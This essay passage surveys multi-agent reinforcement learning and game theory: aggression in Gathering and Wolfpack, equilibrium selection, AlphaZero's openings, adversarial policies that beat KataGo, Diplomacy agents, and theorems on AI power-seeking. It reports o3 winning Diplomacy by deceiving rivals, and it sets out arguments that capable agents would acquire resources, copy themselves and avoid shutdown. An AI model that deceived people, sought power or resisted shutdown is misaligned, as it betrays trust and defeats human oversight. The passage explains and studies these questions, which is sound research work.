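Later work suggests that hunting together, the harder strategy, may not need much capacity. Kazushi Tsutsui's team found in *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning* that artificial predators learned to hunt together when catching prey alone was difficult and they shared the food. Some took on different roles, with one chasing while another lay in ambush. According to Nagoya University's *Cooperative hunting requires less brainpower than previously thought* (2024), simple rules and experience are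 enough for this kind of cooperation. That fits the idea that above a fairly low threshold, the rewards matter more than additional capacity.

Network size may also affect how reliably agents learn, not just what they learn. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) compares networks with 64 and 128 nodes to choose a size for its main experiments. The level of cooperation had a much wider confidence interval with 64 nodes. Researchers who compare two sizes using few training runs could therefore mistake an unlucky run for an effect of capacity.

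### Scarcity, patience and experience

Agents in Gathering became highly aggressive where apples were scarce or absences were long, and were less aggressive where apples were plentiful or absences were short. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When further training changed how often agents fired, they nearly always fired more.

Leibo and colleagues also changed two other properties of the agents, one of which was the discount factor. In both games, agents that gave more weight to later rewards defected more. This makes sense in Gathering, because shooting takes time now and brings extra apples later. With a discount factor of 0.99, an apple 20 steps away counts for about 0.82 of an apple now. With 0.9, it counts for only about 0.12, so few shots would be worth the time. But when apples were very abundant, even patient agents did not learn to attack.

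The same result is harder to explain in Wolfpack. Patient wolves hunted alone more often, although one might expect them to be more willing to wait for their partner. Leibo and colleagues explain the effect of patience in Gathering but not in Wolfpack.

The last property was how much past experience an agent stored and learned from, either 100,000 or 1,000,000 steps. Storing more experience made agents defect less in both games. Leibo and colleagues suggest that in Gathering, extra experience with the rival improves an agent's dodging more than its aim, and that in Wolfpack, extra experience gives the wolves more opportunity to learn to coordinate.

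| What increased | Defection in Gathering | Defection in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Network size | More | Less |
| Weight on later rewards | More | More |
| Stored experience | Less | Less |

The results for Gathering are hard to explain if capability is treated as a single quantity. A larger network and a larger store of experience both give an agent more to learn with, but one made agents more aggressive and the other made them less so. Predicting how agents will behave therefore requires knowing which ability improves. It also requires considering the rival, because when one agent gets better at dodging, the other gains less from shooting.

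We can't rank these effects by size, because Leibo and colleagues show them as curves without numerical values, and any ranking would depend on the ranges they chose. A tenfold change in regrowth time, for example, has no natural equivalent in hidden units. But aggression rose with scarcity for both network sizes, and the larger network was more aggressive throughout, so capacity changed how much agents fought without removing the influence of the situation.

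Each agent also learned as if the other were part of the environment. It could adapt to a rival that shot often, but it could not reason that its own shooting would teach the rival to shoot back. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their model covers only cooperation that arises from habit, not deliberation. An agent that could anticipate retaliation might be more peaceful in Gathering, or it might attack earlier to get its shot in first. The experiments cannot show which, because the agents in both games learned only by habit.

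### When better harvesters collect less

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, put twelve learners of the same type, with the same default network, into a larger apple game. Apples grow back faster near other apples, and an area that agents pick clean never recovers before the game ends. A single hit from the beam removes an agent for 25 steps but, as in Gathering, earns the attacker nothing.

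The researchers kept the rewards and networks fixed and watched behaviour change as the agents learned. For about 900 games, the agents got better at finding apples and learned not to use the beam, which brought them no benefit. Then they became so good at harvesting that they stripped the map of apples, sometimes by the middle of a game. At the worst point they collected fewer than half as many apples as they had at the start of training, when they moved at random.

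After about 1,500 games the trend reversed. Agents learned to remove rivals when apples were scarce, which left more for themselves, and they gradually began to do this when apples were plentiful too. With fewer agents picking at any moment, the apples had time to recover, and the total harvest rose slightly above its original level even as the fighting got worse. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam that agents used to remove rivals, the agents used the apples much less sustainably.

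The same learners became more peaceful and then more violent as training went on, so someone who extrapolated from aggression measured after 800 games would have got the direction wrong. It is also harder to say what counts as defecting in this experiment. Leibo and colleagues treat shooting as the uncooperative choice in Gathering, but in the larger game some shooting protected the shared supply. Late in training, each agent did better with a policy that used the beam, whatever the others did, although the group collected the most when seven of the twelve agents did not use it.

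This also complicates measuring capability by task success, since these agents got better at picking apples while collecting fewer of them. Scores in a mixed-motive game may be low because all the agents are skilled. Perolat and colleagues also mixed agents with large networks and agents with a single hidden layer of five units, but they charted each group's rewards, not how often it used the beam, so the comparison cannot confirm the effect of network size on aggression.

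In another version, only one of the twelve agents could use the beam. That agent used it to take over a small territory and keep the others out, and harvested the apples there sustainably. It collected more apples than the others, which generally exhausted the area left to them.

### Changing the objective or the company

Other researchers changed the agents' preferences. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) gave agents a dislike of unequal results, which economists have used to explain why many people cooperate in experiments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two peaceful agents collect 10 apples each, but that an attack would give one of them 14 and leave the other with 4. A selfish agent would attack. An agent that loses half a point for every apple by which it leads values the attack at 14 − 5 = 9, which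 is less than 10, so it stays peaceful even though it can aim as well as before.

Hughes and colleagues found that giving agents a dislike of inequality promoted cooperation in several sequential dilemmas, partly because it made cooperation easier to learn. In the dilemmas they call intertemporal, the benefit of restraint comes much later, so a learner has trouble connecting the two. A dislike of inequality probably helps because the agent registers an unfair gain immediately. Changing an agent's objective can therefore also change how hard cooperation is to learn, even though a researcher can change one without the other in the formula for the best action.

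Inequity-averse agents may also punish others who take too much, so a kinder objective does not always mean fewer attacks. A selfish agent's behavior may also depend on which agents it learns alongside. In *The Imitation Game*, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) trained agents that treated others as others treated them. When these agents learned alongside selfish ones, the whole group achieved better results, in both two-player and five-player games. One selfish agent's capacity and objective would not have been enough to predict this result.

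Studies from 2026 suggest that cooperation depends partly on factors that have little to do with carrying out a difficult strategy. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) had 32 deep Q-learners choose partners and play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating and defecting were equally easy, since each took a single action. When agents could see only an opponent's last action, telling them who the opponent was reduced mutual cooperation to below 30%. Defectors could pick out partners who always cooperated and avoid those who retaliated. When agents could see the last five or ten actions, mutual cooperation was above 50% even with identities known, and was not clearly different from its level with identities hidden.

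The added ability to recognise individuals led to exploitation here, though a longer record of each opponent offset most of the damage. The difficulty of aiming or coordinating cannot explain either change, so Leibo and colleagues' account of Gathering and Wolfpack covers only some of the ways ability affects cooperation.

The training method can also affect cooperation. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) placed 900 agents on a grid, all controlled by one shared network, and had them play a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. Agents trained with more random exploration cooperated less once learning had stopped. The payoffs alone could not explain this collapse in cooperation. The network's internal representations of situations that called for cooperation and those that called for defection had become hard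 to tell apart.

Cooperation held up better when Weng and Lee split the agents into ten groups and gave each group its own network. They take this as evidence that sharing a network causes the problem. But ten networks have ten times as many parameters as one, so some of the benefit could come from extra capacity. A comparison with a single network ten times as large would help test this.

### What Payne took from Gathering

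Payne's 2017 commentary focused on scarcity. He wrote that the agents cooperated when apples were plentiful, but that when apples were scarce "all hell broke out". He was right that scarcity led to conflict, but this describes only the effect of the situation. He did not mention network size or Wolfpack, and so left out the part of the experiment that bears most directly on whether more capable agents fight more.

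In his argument about war and human sociability, Payne cites the engineer Frederick Lanchester, whose square law of 1916 holds that a force's fighting strength grows with the square of its numbers when all its members can concentrate on the enemy. By that rule, ten fighters are four times as strong as five, which gives people a powerful reason to form large groups and stick together. Payne contrasts this with DeepMind's agents, remarking that picking a digital apple takes less cooperation than hunting a mammoth. The game Wolfpack would have suited his argument well.

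But in Wolfpack, the same study's hunting game, larger networks cooperated more to catch the prey. If Payne is right that war favors groups whose members work well together, then an ability that makes agents better partners could also make their group more dangerous to outsiders. Wolfpack cannot test this, because the wolves could earn rewards only by hunting the prey.

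## Why stronger play fixes behaviour in some games and not in others

The agents in Gathering and Wolfpack were weak players, and much of their behaviour depended on what a small network could learn. In some games, differences in behaviour between systems should mostly disappear as the systems improve, because two perfect players with the same problem should both find the best action. In others, the best action depends on what the other players will do, and even a skilled player may not be able to predict that.

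### What perfect play settles in a zero-sum game

In matching pennies, two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails. The first player wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ.

Suppose the first player shows heads with probability p. Its expected payoff is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 against an opponent who always shows heads, and 1 − 2p against one who always shows tails. An opponent who knows p will choose whichever gives the first player less, so the first player can guarantee an expected payoff of only −|2p − 1|, which is a loss of 0.4 per game when p = 0.7. Its best choice is p = 0.5, which gives an expected payoff of 0 whatever the opponent does. The second player can likewise hold the first to 0 by showing heads and tails with equal probability, so the value of the game is 0.

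John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value of this kind. His minimax theorem can be written as

max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y) = v.

Here x and y are the two players' strategies, which may choose actions at random with set probabilities, and u is the first player's average payoff. The left side is the most the first player can guarantee against an opponent who knows its strategy and plays the best reply. The right side is the lowest average payoff the second player can hold the first player to. Because both sides equal v, a perfect player gets at least v on average against anyone, without having to guess what the opponent is like.

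The theorem fixes the result between perfect players but not always their moves. In noughts and crosses, every opening square leads to a draw if both sides then play perfectly, so one perfect player could always start in the centre and another always in a corner. The choice would not affect the result between them, because in a two-player zero-sum game any optimal strategy for one side gives the value v against any optimal strategy for the other.

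Perfect play also doesn't determine how to treat a weak opponent. Against someone who shows heads 80% of the time, the equal mix still earns 0 on average, while always showing heads earns 0.6. But a player who always shows heads will lose every game if the opponent notices and switches to tails. Two very capable players could reasonably choose differently, depending on how much each trusts its estimate of the opponent.

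### Games with more than one stable outcome

The stag hunt has no such guarantee of a good result. Here are its payoffs in full.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates with probability q, cooperating brings 4q on average and defecting brings 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q, so cooperating is better only when q is above 0.5. A player that thinks the other has a 40% chance of cooperating expects 1.6 from cooperating and 1.8 from defecting, so it defects. At 60%, it expects 2.4 and 2.2, so it cooperates. The game has two pure equilibria, in which neither player randomises: both cooperate, or both defect.

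Both players can see that mutual cooperation is better for both, which may make each more optimistic that the other will cooperate. But each still has to judge whether the other is optimistic enough to cooperate, and the other has to make the same judgment. Game theorists call this the problem of equilibrium selection. A shared history, a convention or sometimes a conversation can solve it, but more calculation from the same payoff table won't necessarily do so.

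The cautious rule that works well in matching pennies does badly here. Defecting guarantees at least 1 and cooperating guarantees nothing, so a player who always chose the best guarantee would defect. Two such players would get 1 each, when both cooperating would have given them 4 each. Unlike in matching pennies, the players' optimal moves are also not interchangeable. If one player follows the cooperative equilibrium and the other the uncooperative one, the cooperator gets 0.

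Repetition creates the same difficulty in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 3 each per round and mutual defection 1 each, while a lone defector gets 5 and its victim 0. In a single round both should defect. Now let the game go on indefinitely, with each player discounting the next round by a factor δ, and let both follow the rule "cooperate until the other defects, then defect forever". Continued cooperation is worth

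3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ).

Defecting at once earns 5, then 1 in every later round, for a discounted total of 5 + δ / (1 − δ). Cooperating, which earns 3 every round, is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, or δ ≥ 0.5.

| Discount factor | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 |

Defecting in every round is also an equilibrium, at any discount factor, because a player gains nothing by cooperating with someone who will always defect. Two pairs of perfect players with the same payoffs and patience could therefore behave differently, with one pair cooperating forever and the other defecting forever.

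Patience favours cooperation in this example because each player foresees how the other will respond. The agents in Gathering could not do this, and patience made them fight more.

A known last round changes the result. Suppose both players know that they will play exactly ten rounds. In round ten, their choices can't affect any later round, so both defect. Both can predict this in round nine, so they know that cooperating then won't lead to cooperation in round ten, and they defect in round nine too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. Each player gets 10 over the whole game, when cooperating throughout would have given each of them 30.

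In this case, better reasoning can make both players worse off, since a pair who never thought of the argument might have cooperated for most of the game. But the argument works only if each player is confident that the other will follow it all the way, and confident that the other is confident of the same thing. Even a very capable player has good reason to cooperate for a while if it suspects that its partner will.

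### Chess programs that agree on quality and differ on openings

Board games are the obvious place to look for near-perfect play. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Move 37 of their second game was so unlike a human move that it is now a standard example of the trouble a commander might have with machine advice. In *Will machines make strategy?* (Engelsberg Ideas), Payne attributes AlphaGo's victory to memory and to searching ahead for good moves, without trying to read Lee's mind. The minimax theorem explains why a program doesn't need to read its opponent's mind in such a game.

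AlphaZero, a later DeepMind system, learned chess entirely from self-play. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports that its games have features that human games lack. The paper also notes that AlphaZero learns to evaluate positions by assuming that both sides play optimally, whereas people do not always assume this when facing a particular opponent.

Still, AlphaZero's opening play came to resemble established theory in many ways. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) followed the system through a million training steps. AlphaZero's neural network gives each legal move a probability, and these probabilities guide its search. At first the network gave White's 20 opening moves equal probability. Between about 25,000 and 60,000 steps, it rapidly adopted recognisable openings. When White began by moving the king's pawn two squares, the combined probability of the four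 best-known replies rose from 20% to 80%. The network's values for the pieces also moved close to the conventional ones.

Entropy measures this narrowing, and is higher the more evenly the network spreads its probability. An even choice among 20 moves has an entropy of 4.32 bits. Three separately trained versions ended at 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 bits, roughly the entropy of an even choice among seven or eight moves. Some of the remaining entropy came from random moves that the designers added to the training games. Recorded human play instead became more varied over time, with the entropy of first moves rising from only 0.33 bits before 1800, when almost everyone moved the king's pawn, to 1.87 bits among top players at the end of the twentieth century.

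So training reliably removed bad moves but did not lead every version to the same good one. The clearest example is the Ruy Lopez, an opening in which White brings out a knight and then a bishop. Black can answer with a pawn move that challenges the bishop (3...a6) or with a knight move called the Berlin Defence (3...Nf6). Of four versions of AlphaZero that differed only in the random numbers used to start and run their training, two preferred the pawn move and two preferred the knight move.

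| Black's reply | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin Defence (3...Nf6) | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| Pawn move (3...a6) | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |
| Bishop move (3...Bc5) | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* describes the split as unsurprising because there is no major theoretical difference between the two main replies. Someone who knew how strong AlphaZero was could have predicted that it would choose a sound reply, but not which one. Human experts would not always have been much help, since they long considered the Berlin slightly worse for Black.

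Four runs is a small sample, and the percentages show how strongly the network favoured each reply before the search, which might have changed some of the moves actually played. Chess is also unsolved, so the two replies may not be exactly equal. If one is slightly better, much stronger versions might all settle on it. But if both lead to a draw with perfect play, a system that optimises only for the result will have no reason to prefer either one, however strong it becomes.

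### Superhuman Go programs that lose to a weak player

The minimax guarantee applies to perfect players, and a system can play far better than any human without being perfect. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, can beat top professionals. In Go, at least one of the two colours has a strategy that never loses, so a perfect player who took each colour half the time would lose at most half its games. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program that won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo, which was running at a setting they estimate to be much stronger than the best humans.

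Unlike in self-play, the attacking program, or adversary, repeatedly played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network for its response to any position, but had no access to the network's internal workings. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without searching ahead. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early and trained a second adversary, which found what they call the cyclic attack. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it, and then surrounds KataGo's ring of stones from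 outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but does not detect the danger. For most of the game, it usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before losing the ring.

More search helped KataGo, but not enough to stop the adversary from winning most games. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which would take over an hour on good home equipment, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Yet the adversary was a poor Go player that lost to human amateurs, while KataGo could beat professionals. A single rating for each player cannot represent these results, because ratings are based on the assumption that a player who beats strong opponents will usually beat weak ones.

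One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage.

KataGo's developers tried to repair the weakness by starting a small share of its training games from positions where the attack was under way. The original adversary stopped working, but after more training against the repaired version, it won 47% of games. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences.

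| Defence | Result against a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|
| Training on hand-picked positions (KataGo, May 2024) | Adversary won 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Adversary won 42% |
| A different type of neural network | Adversary won 78% |

KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move in the first two tests, and the new network did the same in the third. These are deep searches, so hasty play doesn't explain the results. The defences did make attacks harder. One adversary beat the program hardened by nine rounds of training in 81% of games at a shallow search, but in only 4% at a deeper one. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing. Finding new attacks to train on took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. A much larger collection of attacks might therefore produce a safe program, though nobody has shown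 this.

These results also suggest that similar behaviour in strong systems is not always a sign of good play, because the systems can share a mistake. Human players used the cyclic attack against several other leading Go programs, including Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and FineArt. The third defence showed that the flaw does not depend on the type of neural network that most of these programs use. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that only plays copies of itself may never face a position that both copies misjudge, so neither learns from it.

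How much this matters for prediction depends on the opponent. KataGo had been in public use since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. Against ordinary opponents, its rating predicted its results very well. The attack required long practice against an unchanging copy of KataGo. An enemy that captured or bought a military system might well be able to practise against it in the same way.

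### Diplomacy and the problem of conventions

Equilibrium selection matters again in Diplomacy, a board game for seven players. Each player controls a European power and tries to hold 18 of the map's 34 supply centres. Everyone writes orders in secret and reveals them at the same time. A unit usually needs support from another to take a defended province, and players may support one another's units. In the no-press version, players cannot exchange messages and have to signal through their moves.

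The players compete for one fixed prize, so the game is zero-sum, but the minimax theorem's guarantee applies only to two-player games. With seven players, any two can gain together at the expense of a third, so they have a reason to coordinate. They may not care which of them attacks and which supports, but the attack fails if both attack or if the support order doesn't match the move.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without human games. They began with a two-player variant, France against Austria, where the theorem applies. DORA beat top human players with an average score of 78%, after a statistical correction for luck. An opponent trained to exploit DORA then beat it 90.5% of the time. Like KataGo, DORA was superhuman but still some way from perfect, although a fixed strategy is easier to exploit when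 players move simultaneously than when they take turns.

They then trained DORA for the full seven-player game and compared it with SearchBot, an agent that had learned from human games. Seven equal players would average one seventh of the points, or 14.3%. Each agent scored below that when it played alone against six copies of the other. DORA scored 11.0% and SearchBot only 1.1%, so DORA's below-average score isn't evidence that SearchBot was better.

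The most telling comparison was between two versions of DORA that differed only in their random starting point. One version scored 7.5% among six copies of the other, and 3.2% with the places reversed. Bakhtin and colleagues take this as a sign that the two runs had settled on different equilibria. They infer this from the scores and do not compare the two versions' moves directly, but a difference in strength would not easily explain the result, because each version lost heavily when it played alone against copies of the other.

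AlphaZero's training runs also settled on different habits, but in chess the mismatch doesn't put a version that prefers the Berlin Defence at a disadvantage against one that prefers the pawn move. In Diplomacy, a player whose partners expect different behaviour fails to coordinate with them and does worse. A random difference at the start of training therefore affected both how the Diplomacy agents behaved and how well they played.

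An agent that first learned from human games and then improved by self-play reached yet another equilibrium. It scored 36.3% against six SearchBots, more than twice an equal share, but 3.2% against six DORAs. Its success depended on how well its strong play fitted the way the other players played.

### Keeping an agent close to human play

Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) had also started from human games. In *No Press Diplomacy*, they trained an agent, DipNet, to imitate the players in more than 150,000 of them, then trained it further by self-play. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) report that the self-play made DipNet stronger among other self-play agents but weaker among agents that imitated humans. Starting with human data was not enough, because further training pulled the agent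 away from human conventions.

Their solution was to keep pulling it back. Their planning method chooses a policy π to maximise

expected reward − λ · D(π, τ),

where τ is a policy that imitates human players and D measures how far π departs from it. The number λ sets how much departures count. If the planner has enough time to settle, the probability of an action a becomes proportional to τ(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ), where Q(a) is the action's estimated value.

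Suppose, with invented numbers, that humans choose order A 90% of the time and order B 10%, and that A is worth 0.20 and B 0.25. With λ = 0.1, the agent chooses B about 15% of the time, which is close to human habits. With λ = 0.01, it chooses B about 94% of the time. Lowering λ loosens the agent's adherence to human conventions, and here that nearly reverses its behaviour even though its value estimates stay the same.

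The finished agent, Diplodocus, used several values of λ at once. It modelled the other players as a mixture of people who follow convention closely and people who mainly pursue points, then chose its own move with a low λ. This let it predict fairly human behaviour from others without limiting itself to average human play.

Two versions of Diplodocus played in a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants. Each game had one AI agent and six people, who knew that an agent was present but not which player it was. The two versions had average scores of 27% and 26% and ranked first and third among the 43 participants with at least five games. DORA had an average score of 13% and ranked 32nd. The margins of error are too large to prove that Diplodocus is better than the best humans, but the gap between it and DORA is wide.

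Anchoring changes an agent's abilities as well as its disposition, since Diplodocus could predict human moves better than agents trained without an anchor. DORA arguably lacked a capability that the seven-player game requires, but that capability is knowledge of a particular group's habits, and it would have been of little use to an agent playing with six DORAs. A Diplomacy score depends on how well an agent fits with the other players as well as how well it plans, so any claim about an agent's strength needs to specify who the other players were.

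### Agents that can talk

Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, played the full version of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate between moves. Engelsberg Ideas describes it as a board-game engine combined with a language model, and says its online opponents apparently did not know they were playing a machine. Unlike DORA and Diplodocus, Cicero could use messages to propose a joint attack and agree on who would support whom, instead of relying on a convention.

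In the stag hunt, whether a promise to cooperate works depends on trust. A player who believes the promise may raise q above 0.5 and cooperate in return. But the promise doesn't prove intent, because a player who plans to defect also benefits from being believed: defecting brings 3 against a cooperator and only 1 against another defector. Payne notes that negotiation also makes deception possible. Equally skilled negotiators may therefore behave very differently, depending on how much each objects to lying and how often it expects to meet the same partners again.

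General-purpose language models have since played Diplomacy without the special training that Cicero needed. In 2025, the media company Every ran matches, with negotiation, between leading models. It reported that OpenAI's o3 won most often, largely by deceiving its rivals, and that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 did worse because it was reluctant to lie. These models learned from enormous amounts of human writing, which may give them something like Diplodocus's anchor from the start. Later training could strengthen that anchor or, as with DipNet, weaken it.

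Such matches are weak evidence about whether greater capability leads to deception, because o3 and Claude Opus 4 differ in training as well as in skill. A model's behaviour also depends on the software around it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent of this kind as a language model plus a "harness", the code that writes its prompts, processes its answers and keeps track of the state of the task. A model that breaks an old promise because its harness did not store it will look treacherous to the other players. A more informative experiment would keep one model and one harness, vary only the instruction about honesty, and count broken promises and wins.

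## Whether capable agents seek power whatever their goals

Every Diplomacy player wants supply centres, because controlling enough of them wins the game. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, many capable agents would pursue territory and control even if their final goals had nothing to do with either.

### Why a chess robot might want money

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that an AI system with a harmless goal can still cause harm. He described several "drives" that an advanced system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them, including tendencies to improve itself, protect itself and acquire resources.

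A later restatement, *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), uses the example of a chess robot. The robot has a reason to acquire computing power, which it needs to run its algorithms, and money, which would buy it chess books and tutors. It can't play if someone switches it off or locks it in a cupboard, so it also has a reason to value its survival and freedom of action. It might make copies of itself and spread them out, so that losing one would matter less. It would still protect itself, because it can be surer of its own commitment to chess than of anyone else's. The argument doesn't assume that the robot wants money or survival for their own sake.

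Bostrom made a similar list in 2012: survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People fill out their tax returns to save themselves trouble, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. Even an agent with a modest goal could have a reason to seek more resources. If it wanted exactly 32 paperclips, it could use spare resources to keep recounting them, as long as it gave up nothing to get those resources.

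Ability matters in this argument because a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice that resources or survival would help it, and its technology determines whether resources are worth acquiring. In Bostrom's example, an agent with self-copying space probes could collect the resources of many star systems with a single launch, while an agent without them might reasonably stay where it is.

Whether an agent seeks power also depends on its ability relative to its rivals. Bostrom's argument is clearest for an agent with no serious rivals. An agent that competes with equals may arrive to find that others have already taken everything. Bostrom writes that we do not fully understand how strategic considerations change the argument when several powerful agents exist, so the thesis is least certain in strategic settings.

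He also gives exceptions. An agent might change its own goals so that partners can trust its promises, and an agent with reliable advisers may not need more intelligence. An agent that cooperates only because cooperation serves its goal would stop as soon as something else served that goal better, so a long record of good conduct might be poor evidence of what it would do with more power.

### A theorem about keeping options open

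*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of this argument using Markov decision processes, which are simple models of choice over time. The model has a finite set of states, and the agent's action in each state determines the probabilities of the next one. A reward function gives every state a number, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ.

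They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The power of a state s is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here R is a reward function, V* is the maximum discounted reward an agent could collect under R starting from s, and E is the average over a chosen distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent receives the reward for its starting state whatever it does. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step, which keeps it bounded as γ approaches 1.

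Suppose an agent stands before two doors. The left door opens onto a hall with one exit, which leads to end state A. The right door opens onto a hall with three exits, which lead to B, C and D. The agent stays in whichever end state it reaches. Every state's reward is an independent random draw between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely.

If γ is close to 1, the agent spends so long in the end state that the reward in the hall hardly matters, so it should head for the end state with the highest reward. Each of the four end states is equally likely to be the best, and the right door leads to three of them, so it is optimal three times in four. The left hall has a power of about 1/2, the average of one draw, and the right hall about 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. An agent with γ = 0 cares only about the next step, so it compares the two halls and goes right half the time.

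The theorem compares a reward function with its rearrangements, which assign the same reward values to different states. It does not require the rewards to be random.

| | A | B | C | D | Best door |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | Left |
| Swap A and B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | Right |
| Swap A and C | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | Right |
| Swap A and D | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | Right |

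The symmetry condition is that the options behind the right door include a copy of those behind the left, meaning that swapping the labels of some states turns every option on the left into one on the right. When this holds, at least as many rearrangements favour the right door as the left. If the right door also offers something extra that could be the single best option, more rearrangements favour the right than the left.

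Turner and colleagues apply similar reasoning to Pac-Man. A player that runs into a ghost gets one final screen, while a player that stays alive can still reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few resemble the game's own score. Likewise, if shutdown is an end state in the model of a robot, most reward functions would favour avoiding it.

"Most" in the theorem can mean a very small majority. If the left door led to 100 end states and the right door to 101, the right door would be optimal about 50.2% of the time and the theorem would still be true. A step that a patient agent can easily reverse also has little effect on its power. If the agent can move back and forth between two states at will, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the power of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ, or 0.01 when γ is 0.99.

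An action that leads to more power is not always more likely to be optimal, either. In a counterexample in Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the first is optimal only one time in three. This can happen because power is an average over reward functions, and an action may bring a large gain under a few of them and a small loss under most.

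### Agents that are less than perfect

No trained system is optimal in a complicated world. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaced optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. A decision-making procedure is retargetable if, whenever its settings lead it to the smaller of two sets of outcomes, rearranging those settings in some way would lead it to the larger set.

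In a version of Pac-Man with three outcomes (death, a cherry and an apple), an agent that values these at 10, 5 and 0 lets the ghost catch it. Swapping the value of death with that of either fruit makes the agent survive, so at least twice as many settings lead to survival as to death. This result doesn't require the agent to maximise anything. It also holds for a rule that reads a number from 1 to 6 and dies only on a 1, but not for a rule that always chooses death, because no change of settings would alter that rule's choice.

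A rule that ignores rewards and picks one of the final outcomes at random also passes the test. In the two-door example, this rule would go right three times in four, as often as the optimal agent does. So counting how often an agent ends up with more options doesn't show that it wants power or anything else.

But an agent can only choose an outcome it is able to reach. One that chooses between the doors by tossing a coin goes right half the time, whatever its goal. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. A deep Q-network, the type of learner used in Gathering, explores too poorly to leave the first room, so changing the rewards for items elsewhere has no effect on its behavior. A better explorer will stay if the key in the first room is worth more than the sword in another, and leave if the values are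 swapped. Go-Explore, a stronger algorithm, can reach far more of the temple, so many more rewards can lead it out of the first room.

Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive learning algorithms are generally more retargetable. On their account, the agents of 2022 did not resist shutdown, even where resisting would have brought more reward, because they could not learn the long sequences of actions required. This informal argument, added to a theorem, is the strongest link between capability and power-seeking in their work. The theorem itself concerns a training process and its possible settings, and does not cover how capable a system must be before it seeks power.

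It also doesn't predict what a particular training process will produce, because developers don't choose rewards at random. If they gave end state A the highest reward 95% of the time, optimal agents would go left 95% of the time, even though the symmetry would be intact. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but warn that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage the wrong kind of power-seeking. A trained system may also pursue something other than its reward because, as Turner and Tadepalli point out, rewards change a network during training but don't guarantee that it will try to maximise them in new situations.

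The theorems also don't cover most interactions between agents. Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand when an agent that seeks power in their sense would take it away from others. In the two-door example, nobody loses anything when the agent goes right.

### How much power is worth taking

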